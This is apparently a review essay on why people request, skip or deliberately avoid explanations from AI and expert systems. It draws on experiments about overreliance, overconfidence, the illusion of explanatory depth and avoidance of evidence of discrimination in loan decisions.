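The expert who has studied the accounts expects a rating of about 3 and sees an 8. The expert can't ignore a gap that large, but it is too small to prove that the program is broken, since the expert might have missed something. In Dhaliwal's experiment, people asked for explanations most often when the gap was in this middle range. The How explanation would show that the rule had counted all the unsold furniture as if it were cash. An equally qualified colleague who read the recommendation first could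 miss the problem, so expertise helps only if the expert applies it before accepting the answer.

### Do experts ask when it matters?

Low request rates would be less worrying if the people who rarely asked for explanations were experts who asked only when the advice was bad. The evidence partly supports this. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, experts were more likely than others to recognise the assistant's hallucinations, but they protected themselves by ignoring the false statements, without needing an explanation. If experts handle many errors this way, counting their requests will underestimate how many errors they notice.

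Whether experts ask more often than novices depends on the study and on the kind of explanation. Dhaliwal found that expertise changed the types of explanation people used but not the proportion they used. Participants used "feedback" explanations, which come after a recommendation, more than "feedforward" explanations, which come before it. That fits the four steps, since a recommendation can't surprise a user before the program makes it.

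*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, 2006) found a larger difference between experts and novices. In the study, 64 partners and managers (the experts) and 82 senior and junior staff (the novices) worked on a complex insolvency case with a fully working expert system. The experts were more likely to use feedback explanations, which come after a recommendation and can reveal that it is bad. The novices made more use of feedforward explanations and of factual knowledge such as definitions.

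But the more experts used feedback explanations, the more closely they followed the program's recommendations. This would be good if the program was right and the explanations resolved unfounded doubts. If the program was wrong, a persuasive explanation could lead an expert to drop a justified objection. It is also possible that experts who were already inclined to agree opened more explanations.

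In another study, *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, Nah and Benbasat (2004) asked groups of experts and groups of novices to assess a loan application from a fictional company. They gave each group five years of financial statements and an expert system called FINALYZER. The groups rated six aspects of the company, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management, from 1 to 10. The system persuaded experts less than novices, and experts also agreed less with one another. Nah and Benbasat attribute this partly to ego, because experts have a stake in their own judgement and may defend it against advice that contradicts it.

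In this experiment, an expert who resisted FINALYZER's analysis was also disagreeing with six senior analysts. The researchers had built the system from the reasoning of these analysts, who had 12 to 23 years of experience, and its analyses matched the ratings they had agreed on for the same case. The experiment counted those ratings as the correct answers, so resisting the system did not count as catching a mistake, though the expert might still have been right.

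Nah and Benbasat adapted FINALYZER from Dhaliwal's experiment, so the disagreement associated with more explanation requests in that experiment was probably also disagreement with reasonable advice. Neither experiment can show that experts ask more often about wrong recommendations. Testing this would require giving the same experts correct recommendations, plausible errors and absurd errors, with an explanation available for each. If they asked about the plausible errors much more often than about the correct recommendations, their low overall request rate would be reassuring.

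## The cost in time and effort

A user who notices something odd in an output has to decide whether finding the reason is worth the time. Skipping the explanation is often sensible, since most outputs are correct and reading the explanations for them would change nothing. But users have to guess how often the system is wrong and how much the explanation would reveal, and they can guess badly.

### Weighing up a request

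An inequality can describe the choice. The user asks for an explanation if

*p* × *r* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, and *r* is the chance that the explanation would reveal the error. *V* is the loss the user would avoid by catching the error, and *C* is the time and effort it takes to read the explanation. This is a simplification for illustration. Users don't do this calculation before clicking a link, and it leaves out curiosity and the wish to learn.

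Suppose a wrong output causes ten minutes of rework, and an explanation takes 40 seconds to read and would expose half of all errors. A user who thinks the program is wrong 5% of the time expects the explanation to save an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 minutes, or 15 seconds. Reading it takes longer than that, so the user skips it. If the program is really wrong 20% of the time, the explanation saves an average of 60 seconds, and skipping it is a mistake. Reading saves time on average only when the error rate is above about 13%.

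Surprise leads users to request explanations because it raises *p*. In the previous section's example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the user was surprised by 20 of those and by 95 correct ones. About 17% of the surprising recommendations were therefore wrong, compared with 3% of the others. With the same ten minutes of rework, an explanation is worth about 52 seconds for a surprising recommendation and 10 seconds for any other.

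A user who follows the inequality opens 115 of the 1,000 explanations. Reading them takes 77 minutes and exposes ten errors, which saves 100 minutes of rework. Opening all 1,000 would take eleven hours and save about four hours of rework. The best request rate for this user is therefore 11.5%, even though 40 of the 50 errors go uncorrected.

That rate is best only for the user, because *V* counts only the user's own losses. If a bank clerk passes on a wrong loan assessment, the applicant may lose a business, while the clerk may lose only a few minutes. The clerk can therefore be right to skip the explanation to save time, even though the applicant would gladly have had the clerk spend 40 seconds on it.

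### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to the time and effort required and to the benefits. Several earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs. The researchers suspected that checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the ingredients, the user still has to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

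The researchers could vary the work involved by using mazes. Participants had to choose the true exit from four. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its suggestion was wrong for about 20% of the mazes. In some versions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
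|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the path was highlighted | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the others |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made an error | Less overreliance when errors were more obvious |
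| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Payment given up in return for an explanation | Participants gave up more for explanations that saved more work |

Without the overlap between studies, the total is 731 people.

#### Task difficulty

The mazes in Study 1 measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, presumably because checking took more work. Highlighting the path clearly reduced these errors only in the hardest mazes, where tracing a line is much quicker than finding the way out. If the published estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the hardest mazes were 5.7 times as high without the path (95% interval 2.4 to 16).

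Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that the path made no difference in the easy mazes, but this is less certain. The interval for that comparison includes an effect as large as the one in the hardest mazes. The easy mazes were also ones that all six people in a pretest had solved, so participants probably accepted few wrong answers even without the path, which would make any reduction hard to detect.

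#### Explanation difficulty

Study 2 compared the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). The directions described the full route, but participants had to match each one to a square in the maze. They accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes. A further analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything a user needs and still not help because it takes too much work to apply.

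In Study 3, the researchers made the AI's errors easier to see. In one version, the path stopped at the wall that the AI had wrongly crossed, and in another, it continued in blue on the other side. None of the 15 people who saw this second version accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but a real program could rarely offer this kind of explanation, because a program that could detect that its path crossed a wall would not have suggested that exit.

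#### Payment

In Study 4, each participant did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so a complete check was worth about 0.25 cents at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earned 0.25 cents in less than a second and 12.5 cents in about 38 seconds. Overreliance was lower at the high bonus, as the inequality predicts.

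This does not show that people read explanations more carefully for more money, because the published comparison combines participants who had a highlighted path with those who did not. The half without one could only have checked by working on the maze themselves.

The first three studies paid no bonus, so participants had no financial reason to check anything. They must have checked some answers anyway, because clearer explanations reduced overreliance. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do a good job. If *V* includes such motives, the inequality can fit nearly any behaviour, because a researcher can always assume that someone who checked enjoyed checking. The studies can, however, test whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction when the time, effort or benefit of checking changes.

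#### Putting a price on an explanation

Study 5 used a method from psychology called cognitive effort discounting, which measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental work. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. If the participant took it, the next offer fell to 25, and if the participant refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the researchers took the gap between 100 and the final offer as the value of the explanation.

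Participants valued the highlighted path 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they valued it 19 credits more than written directions (10 to 28). The 19 credits were worth about 1.9 cents, or about six seconds of pay at the usual rate. Participants received credits only for correct answers, so these values reflect a better chance of being right as well as less work.

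The exact values may be unreliable, because the printed formula for later offers can raise the offer after a participant accepts an explanation, for example from 25 credits to 37.5, when the method should lower it. This may be only a misprint.

Study 5 comes closest to measuring requests, because participants chose whether to have an explanation. The other studies showed the explanation automatically and measured overreliance. But participants in Study 5 had already done ten mazes with the explanations and knew what they would get, whereas someone looking at a closed "why?" panel may have no idea what is inside.

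Mazes also suit the theory unusually well, because a highlighted path lets the user check an answer completely. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early, without publishing the figures. They think the hard version, which had five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy because people could skim for key words. That is plausible, but what most users of chatbots and decision support systems do is closer to reading text than to solving mazes.

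### Evidence one click away

If checking takes less time and effort, more people should also do it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker. The AI gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty on each of eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could click on two boxes in the same window to read the documents behind the verdict.

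These documents contained evidence for the verdict rather than an account of the AI's reasoning, but people similarly had to choose whether to open them. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with figures of 10% to 28% for clicks on external links in earlier research. In one of those studies, the figure was how often people clicked at least one link. Opening both documents for every claim is a stricter measure, so the real gap is probably larger than the difference between these figures.

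Easier access is only one possible reason for the gap. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and it reported less than 50% certainty for half of the claims. If a user believes that an output has a 50% chance of being wrong, and each error causes ten minutes of rework, an explanation that would expose half of all errors can be expected to save two and a half minutes on average. Participants were also paid to evaluate the AI and had up to five minutes for each claim.

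A comparison within the experiment avoids these problems. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a written explanation or only the verdict and certainty. Among those without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so participants who saw one had less to learn from opening them. A click took the same time and effort in every group, so the difference must come from what participants expected to gain.

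People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). This fits the inequality, because someone who trusts a system thinks each output is less likely to be wrong. The effect could also run the other way, since people who read the documents could find the AI's mistakes and trust it less.

### Finishing the task first

The inequality applies to one output at a time, but an explanation can also help with later ones. A user who learns that a program ignores unsold stock can look out for that fault in future. Suppose the 40-second explanation is worth 15 seconds for the current output but also saves one second on each of the next 200. It is then worth 215 seconds, and a user who considers only the current output will wrongly skip it.

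In *Paradox of the Active User*, Carroll and Rosson (1987) described why people pass up such benefits. People learning office software were so intent on producing something, such as a finished letter, that they would not stop to learn how the program worked. Learning would have helped them produce letters faster, so their concern with getting work done made them less productive. Carroll and Rosson called this the production paradox.

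On-demand explanations are especially vulnerable to the production paradox because they interrupt the task the user wants to finish. The paradox also suggests that a higher error rate might not increase requests for explanations much. If users care only about the current task, they may redo an unreliable program's work instead of finding out where it goes wrong.

Ignoring future benefits is sometimes reasonable. Someone who uses a tax program once a year will have forgotten the explanation by the next return, and a doctor with a patient waiting may have no time to spare. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They would have to read such evidence only once to learn how often the tool is wrong.

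### When a longer explanation is worth more

Shortening explanations to get more people to read them can backfire, because a short explanation may reveal too little to be worth reading. Suppose an output has a 20% chance of being wrong and an undetected error wastes ten minutes. A 20-second explanation that exposes one error in ten saves an average of 12 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to read. A 60-second explanation that exposes nine in ten saves an average of 108 seconds, so it is the better use of time.

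In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found some support for this in a study of a music recommender. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, or how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, or how much of the system it describes. An explanation is less sound if it gives a simplified rule that the program does not use, and less complete if it leaves out a step.

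Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. Some received explanations that were both sound and complete, some received ones that were moderately so, and the rest received ones with one quality but little of the other. The less complete versions omitted, for example, a diagram of how the program turned a list of favourite artists into song recommendations.

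The researchers expected the medium version to offer the best balance of benefit and burden. They estimated benefit from two questions about whether the time was worthwhile, and burden from ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The balance was better for participants who received more complete explanations. Explanations that were complete but less sound did best, with a net score more than three times that of either the medium version or the sound but incomplete one.

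The complete but less sound version reduced the program's 100 decision trees (sets of yes-or-no rules) to a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. It was easy to read, but some participants could tell it was wrong. One could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness, and this group gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. Participants put more trust in the explanations that were both sound and complete, which still had a good balance of benefit and effort, and those who saw them got three of the four best scores for understanding. People may therefore read an easier but less accurate explanation more at first and less later.

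With four or five people per version, any of these differences could be due to chance. Kulesza and colleagues also did not measure how often people request explanations, because a researcher handed the explanations to participants. In the questions about benefits, participants judged whether a whole session of up to two hours was worthwhile, including the time they spent giving the recommender feedback. A listener at home may feel differently about reading a full page on one song.

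### When users cannot fix the problem

An explanation that exposes an error has little value to a user who cannot do anything about it. Kulesza and colleagues note that users in the study by Bunt and colleagues had very little interest in explanations when they had no direct control over a program's reasoning. The user can often ignore the faulty output, and the explanation is then worth whatever that saves. But the fault will return, and noticing it again may be more annoying than not knowing about it.

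Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, tested the effects of explanations and feedback with a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. They recruited 180 people for an experiment with a weak version, about 76% accurate, and another 180 for one with a strong version, about 94% accurate. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some could correct the program's answers or tell it which words were important, while others could give no feedback.

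With the weak version, participants who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted the program less. The opposite was true of participants who could give feedback. Participants who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback therefore had the worst experience.

There is only weak evidence that explanations frustrated people by showing them faults they couldn't fix, as the researchers had expected. Explanations increased frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the program's poor quality, and one complained that it had not highlighted the best words. With the strong version of the program, average frustration was lower (2.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9), and neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on it.

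The time people spent reading the influential words did not make their feedback more useful either. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied participants' corrections to the weak version, its accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, with almost no difference between participants who had seen explanations and those who had not.

Participants saw the explanations automatically, so the study does not show whether the weak version would have discouraged people from requesting them. It probably would have, because users who saw from one explanation that the program relied on irrelevant words, and who couldn't change this, would know the program was poor and learn little from opening another. Request rates could therefore be low for weak systems as well as for good ones that users have stopped doubting.

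### Whether skipping is rational

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Their results support this, because people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier or mistakes had larger consequences. But people can respond to changes in effort and stakes and still misjudge when checking is worthwhile. Someone who thinks a program is wrong 5% of the time when the true rate is 20% might check more often for a larger bonus, yet still skip far too many explanations at every level of pay.

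Users who feel that explanations are helping can fail to notice how much time the explanations take. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people using AI to find arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. All participants said that explanations helped them check the AI's results, and one said the work went "much faster". But on average, the work took about twice as long when the AI gave explanations as when it didn't. The participant who made the comment had been faster with explanations in one part of the study, and the others may have used the extra time to work more carefully.

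In that study, the explanations felt quicker to use than they were. The people Bunt and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, expected explanations to take too much effort. They may have been right about their own software, but a user who has never opened an explanation has to guess how long it is and how useful it will be. The next section describes evidence that users often underestimate the usefulness.

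The error rate may be the hardest term to judge. In the maze studies, participants first practised with the AI and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this training because people in their pilot studies had behaved erratically before they were familiar with the AI. Most software offers no such training, so users learn only from the errors they notice.

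Skipping explanations can be self-reinforcing. If a program is wrong 20% of the time and the user notices only a quarter of the errors, it will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. A 40-second explanation then seems worth only 15 seconds of the user's time instead of 60, so the user skips it. The explanations would have exposed some of the errors the user missed, so skipping them keeps the user's estimate at 5%.

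## Overconfidence, undervaluation and deliberate avoidance

Users can place too little value on an explanation even if they know exactly how often the system is wrong. Some are overconfident and think they already know enough without it. Some undervalue it because they do not see how it would combine with what they know. Others deliberately avoid it because they suspect it contains something they would rather not find out. The first two groups misjudge what the explanation offers, but those who avoid it may have guessed its contents correctly.

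### Confidence in one's own skill

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, studied how people's view of their own knowledge affects their use of an adviser. They had 529 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk play the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners split every bill equally and each orders a hotdog or a lobster. In a single round, lobster always earns a player more points. It earns 24 instead of 20 if the other two order hotdogs, and about 13 instead of 9 if they both order lobster. But all three do better if everyone orders hotdogs than if everyone orders lobster.

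The other two diners were programs that tended to copy the participant's last order. Sometimes they ordered lobster after the participant ordered a hotdog, or a hotdog after the participant ordered lobster, and how often they did so changed between games. Participants had to work out these patterns over three games of about 50 rounds.

Participants could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended. For some participants, a bar chart of the estimated points per round for each dish automatically appeared above the recommendation. Participants who ignored the Guru never saw the chart. Because the chart came with the advice, the experiment recorded requests for advice, not requests for explanations.

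Before the game, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. After some training, they took an eleven-question quiz on the rules and the best moves. Those who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the quiz (correlation −0.30) and made slightly fewer of the best choices in the game (−0.10). Schaffer and colleagues therefore treat a high familiarity rating as a sign of overconfidence.

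People with higher familiarity ratings consulted the Guru less and followed its advice less. In the researchers' statistical model, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a drop of about 7 percentage points in the share of rounds in which participants followed the advice. On average, they followed it in only 33% of rounds. Someone who ignored the Guru and ordered at random would match about half of its recommendations, so the researchers seem to have counted rounds without a consultation as not following the advice. If so, the measure mixes people who did not ask with people who asked and disagreed.

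Ignoring the Guru was a mistake for most people. Participants made the best choice in 59% of rounds, while the Guru made it in 78% when it had no deliberate errors and still in 60% when those errors were largest.

The chart had a clear effect on following advice only in the quarter of participants who rated their own familiarity lowest. In that group, people with the chart followed the advice in about 40% of rounds, compared with 30% for those without it. In the quarter with the highest ratings, people with the chart knew less about what the other diners were doing, which Schaffer and colleagues attribute to information overload. These subgroups had only 50 to 90 people each, so the differences between them are less certain than the overall result.

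#### Confidence in the system

Participants who claimed more familiarity reported more trust in the Guru but used it less. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been polite, or may have thought the advice was good but that they could do better.

Response habits are another possibility. Participants reported both familiarity and trust by agreeing with statements, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. If those people also hurried through the quiz and the game, they would appear familiar, trusting, ignorant and uninterested in advice without being overconfident. The researchers removed participants who gave the same answer to every question, but that would not exclude people with a milder tendency to agree.

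Researchers have to measure users' confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the system. Users with too much of either may leave an explanation unopened, but they make opposite errors. A bank clerk who trusts a loan program too much accepts its bad recommendations, while one who is too sure of their own judgement rejects its good ones. A researcher can ask the clerk how many of ten loans they would judge correctly and how many the program would, then compare both estimates with the true scores. A researcher who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the most self-assured participants in the Diner's Dilemma were the Guru's keenest users.

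### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also overrate how well they understand the system itself. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a general form of this mistake, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how things such as tides and rainbows work, but they rate their understanding lower after someone asks them to explain.

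*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and the proposed causes of the illusion. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. People usually notice at once when they don't know a country's capital, but an explanation of the tides has no obvious point at which it is complete. People also mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how the parts work together. A user who has read that a program considers income and credit history may feel that they know how it decides.

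Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI outputs produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The explanations coloured each fact about the borrower red for raising the predicted risk or blue for lowering it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

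The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and supervised another 40 by video call. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the program from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After five minutes with the predictions alone | 4.33 | No such stage |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
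| After an eight-question test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The 4.33 in the first row matters most for on-demand explanations because these people had not yet seen one. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the different facts about a borrower. Users who think they understand that after five minutes have little reason to click on "why?".

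Seeing the explanations raised the average by 0.42 points, though part of the increase could come from the extra time with the program. Participants then took a test in which they predicted the program's output for new borrowers. Online participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and supervised participants answered 2.85, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. If explanations increase confidence more than understanding, opening one could make a user less likely to open the next.

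However, the test was strict because most questions required people to choose the right band of risk, such as 61% to 80%. Someone could know which facts mattered most and still choose the wrong band.

The supervised group's ratings fell clearly when they had to write an explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's study. The online group spent less time writing (an average of 6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9) and perhaps did not try hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge. Their ratings fell clearly only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. Most software never tests its users in this way, so users who overrate their understanding can continue to do so.

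What people say about explanations they skip is uncertain in the same way. In the tutoring experiment, some students skipped explanations because the hint seemed clear. They may have been right, but only a test of their understanding could have confirmed it.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

People who judge their own knowledge accurately may still not see how an explanation would help them use that knowledge. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this in an experiment on loans, described in *Value of AI Explanations* (2025). Chan registered the design in advance, with a planned sample of 1,000 people.

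Each participant predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The borrower had spent two years out of work, and an AI had labelled them a high default risk. Participants could buy a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label. They then learned from a free private note that the borrower had spent the two years on an accredited training course and had not lost a job. Participants then chose again how much to offer for the explanation.

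The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that an employer had dismissed the borrower. The note therefore undermines the label if the gap was the main reason for it, but not if the main reason was something else, such as a low income. A participant who has the note needs the explanation to know which is true.

To illustrate how much this can be worth, suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap was the main feature. Suppose also that a borrower labelled high-risk defaults 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time if the label rests on a gap that turns out to be harmless. These numbers are invented.

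| What the participant has | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Default | 80% |
| Explanation only | Default, whichever feature it names | 80% |
| Note only | Default | 55% |
| Note and explanation | Repayment if it names the gap, otherwise default | 75% |

Without the note, the explanation cannot change the prediction, so its only value is to satisfy curiosity. The note makes the case less certain, and the explanation then raises the chance of being right from 55% to 75%. If a correct prediction earns a dollar, a participant should be willing to pay up to 20 cents more for the explanation after reading the note than before.

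Participants without guidance did the opposite. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the December 2025 version of Chan's paper, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6% after they received the note. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only among participants who had been taught the logic in a short lesson with two cases, one in which the explanation names the feature in the note and one in which it does not.

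Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning. To value an explanation before seeing it, people have to imagine what it might reveal and work out what they would do in each case. Participants may instead have treated the note as a replacement for the explanation, feeling less need for further information because they had just learned something about the borrower.

Chan used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to give participants a reason to state the most they would pay. Each participant makes an offer, and the computer then draws a random price. If that price is no higher than the offer, the participant buys at the random price. Participants gain nothing by offering less than they would pay, because the offer determines only whether they buy, not the price.

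Everyone made the offer without the note first, so the second offer may have fallen because interest in the explanation had faded. Chan's design allows a check on this, because half of the participants could see the explanation only after they had locked in their prediction. It could no longer help them by then, so their offers measure curiosity. If offers fell just as much in that half, fading curiosity would be a better account than faulty reasoning. Fading curiosity would not explain why offers rose after the lesson, although a lesson about the uses of an explanation could also make people think they ought to want one.

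Outside the laboratory, this mistake would most affect people who have information the system lacks. In the earlier example of the furniture maker, an expert who knows that the stock is unsaleable needs the explanation to find out whether the liquidity rating includes it. If the expert reasons like Chan's unguided participants, however, knowing about the stock would make them feel less need for the explanation.

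### Choosing not to know

Explanation avoidance means declining an available explanation because of what it might reveal. Chan studied this in the main experiment, in which participants decided on real loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of unemployed borrowers who had each asked a private American lender for $10,000. An AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

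Chan (2025) registered the design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Participants knew that their answers would determine what happened to the two borrowers if the researchers randomly selected their response. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a bonus that did not depend on the loans, while the other half's bonus depended on repayment. The fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.00, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary in an online research library.

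The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's study chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Each participant had one chance to ask, so the 45% is both a request rate and the share of users who ever asked. The rate would probably be lower for an ordinary "why?" link, because users can ignore a link without making any decision, while Chan's participants had to answer yes or no.

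#### The effect of the bonus

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the risk scores. They were also more likely to skip the explanation, by 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) in Altiorem's summary. The difference was clearest when the experiment presented the explanation as a check on whether the AI had used sensitive characteristics such as race.

These participants had a financial reason to avoid the explanation. The safest way to earn the dollar was to reject the borrower whom the AI had labelled high-risk. If the explanation revealed that the label depended partly on the borrower's race or gender, rejecting that borrower would be harder to justify. Participants who didn't see the explanation had what economists call moral wiggle room, because they could earn the dollar and still think of the decision as purely financial.

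When the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk label, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people's decisions stayed the same.

A comparison with telephone numbers provides the best evidence that people were avoiding the moral problem rather than the reading. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their telephone number was odd or even. The explanation was still optional, and the bonus worked the same way. If people with a repayment bonus just wanted to finish faster, they should have skipped the explanation more often than the other bonus group here too, but the two groups skipped it at nearly the same rate.

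The versions of the paper differ slightly on this point. According to the November 2025 abstract, reproduced in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), the effect "disappeared" when the experiment hid the demographic details or presented the explanation as purely financial. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, writes that it "faded". The later word is safer because an experiment can miss a small gap. Estimates of the original gap also vary, from 8.8 points in Altiorem's summary to about 10 in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's. Both summaries give the same figures for the second experiment.

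#### How much skipping is avoidance

The repayment bonus explains only a small part of the skipping. If 8.8 points is a 19.5% increase, about 45% of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, even though they had no money at stake. Roughly half of the whole sample skipped. Since half of the participants had the repayment bonus, removing it would reduce that share by about four points.

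Four points may understate total avoidance, because people with a fixed bonus may also prefer not to learn that an AI discriminates, simply because it is unpleasant to know. One could estimate this by comparing how often people with a fixed bonus skipped explanations about race and explanations about telephone numbers. But many of them probably skipped explanations to save time and effort, or because a score above 90% seemed conclusive.

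Participants disapproved of avoidance in others. In another part of the experiment, they could pay a small amount to reduce another person's bonus. Altiorem reports that they took away 13.3% of earnings from people with a repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, and that the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Loan officers might therefore open an explanation if they expect colleagues to learn whether they did, but usually nobody else knows.

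### Telling the reasons apart

Asking users why they skipped an explanation will not reliably reveal the reason. Overconfident users do not know they are overconfident, and few people will admit to avoiding evidence of discrimination. All of them could naturally answer, "I didn't need it." Experiments can provide better evidence by changing one factor and recording whether users request more explanations.

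| What the researcher changes | Why users had skipped, if requests rise |
|---|---|
| Shows users their own score on a test of the task or of how the system works | They overrated their skill or understanding |
| Shows users the system's true error rate | They trusted the system too much |
| Teaches users how the explanation combines with what they know | They did not see its use |
| Removes sensitive details, or the reward for ignoring them | They were avoiding what it might reveal |
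| Makes the explanation quicker to read | It took too much time |

Changing the stakes is another way to test for avoidance. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. In Chan's main experiment, a bonus for repayment reduced requests for explanations but increased requests for predictions. Checking a maze could only help participants earn the bonus, while checking for discrimination could give them a reason to forgo it. A request rate that falls as the user's own stake rises is therefore a sign of avoidance.

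Prices can distinguish indifference from avoidance. Someone who sees no use in an explanation would pay nothing for it but would accept it for free, while someone who is avoiding it would give up money to keep it closed. A method that doesn't allow negative offers records both as zero.

The reasons can also overlap. Participants in Chan's second experiment may have offered less for the explanation because reading the private note made them more confident in their own prediction. They would then be overconfident as well as bad at contingent reasoning. Asking how confident they were before and after reading the note would help separate the two. If offers fell even among people whose confidence had not risen, overconfidence could not fully account for the drop.

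The comparison is harder with data from real workplaces because nobody assigns the conditions at random. A bank might find that loan officers on commission open fewer explanations than salaried ones. That could be avoidance, but officers on commission may also be busier or more experienced. Avoidance is more likely if the difference appears for explanations that mention personal characteristics but not for equally long ones about income and debt.

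### Three motives for seeking information

In 2020, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a general account of why people seek or avoid information. They argue that people estimate whether the information will help them act (instrumental value), how it will make them feel (hedonic value) and whether it will improve their understanding of the world (cognitive value). A positive estimate leads people to seek the information, a negative one leads them to avoid it, and an estimate of zero leaves them indifferent. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply this account to AI explanations in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*.

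The account improves on a simple comparison of time saved with time spent because it includes curiosity and allows an explanation to have negative value even if reading it takes no time.

Beretta and Rinzivillo link each motive to biases that distort the estimate:

- People misjudge instrumental value if they trust automated systems too much, or if they overestimate their ability to change an outcome.
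- They misjudge hedonic value if they are too optimistic to look into risks, or if they expect bad news to upset them more than it will.
- They misjudge cognitive value if they think they already understand the system, or if they look only for information that confirms their beliefs.

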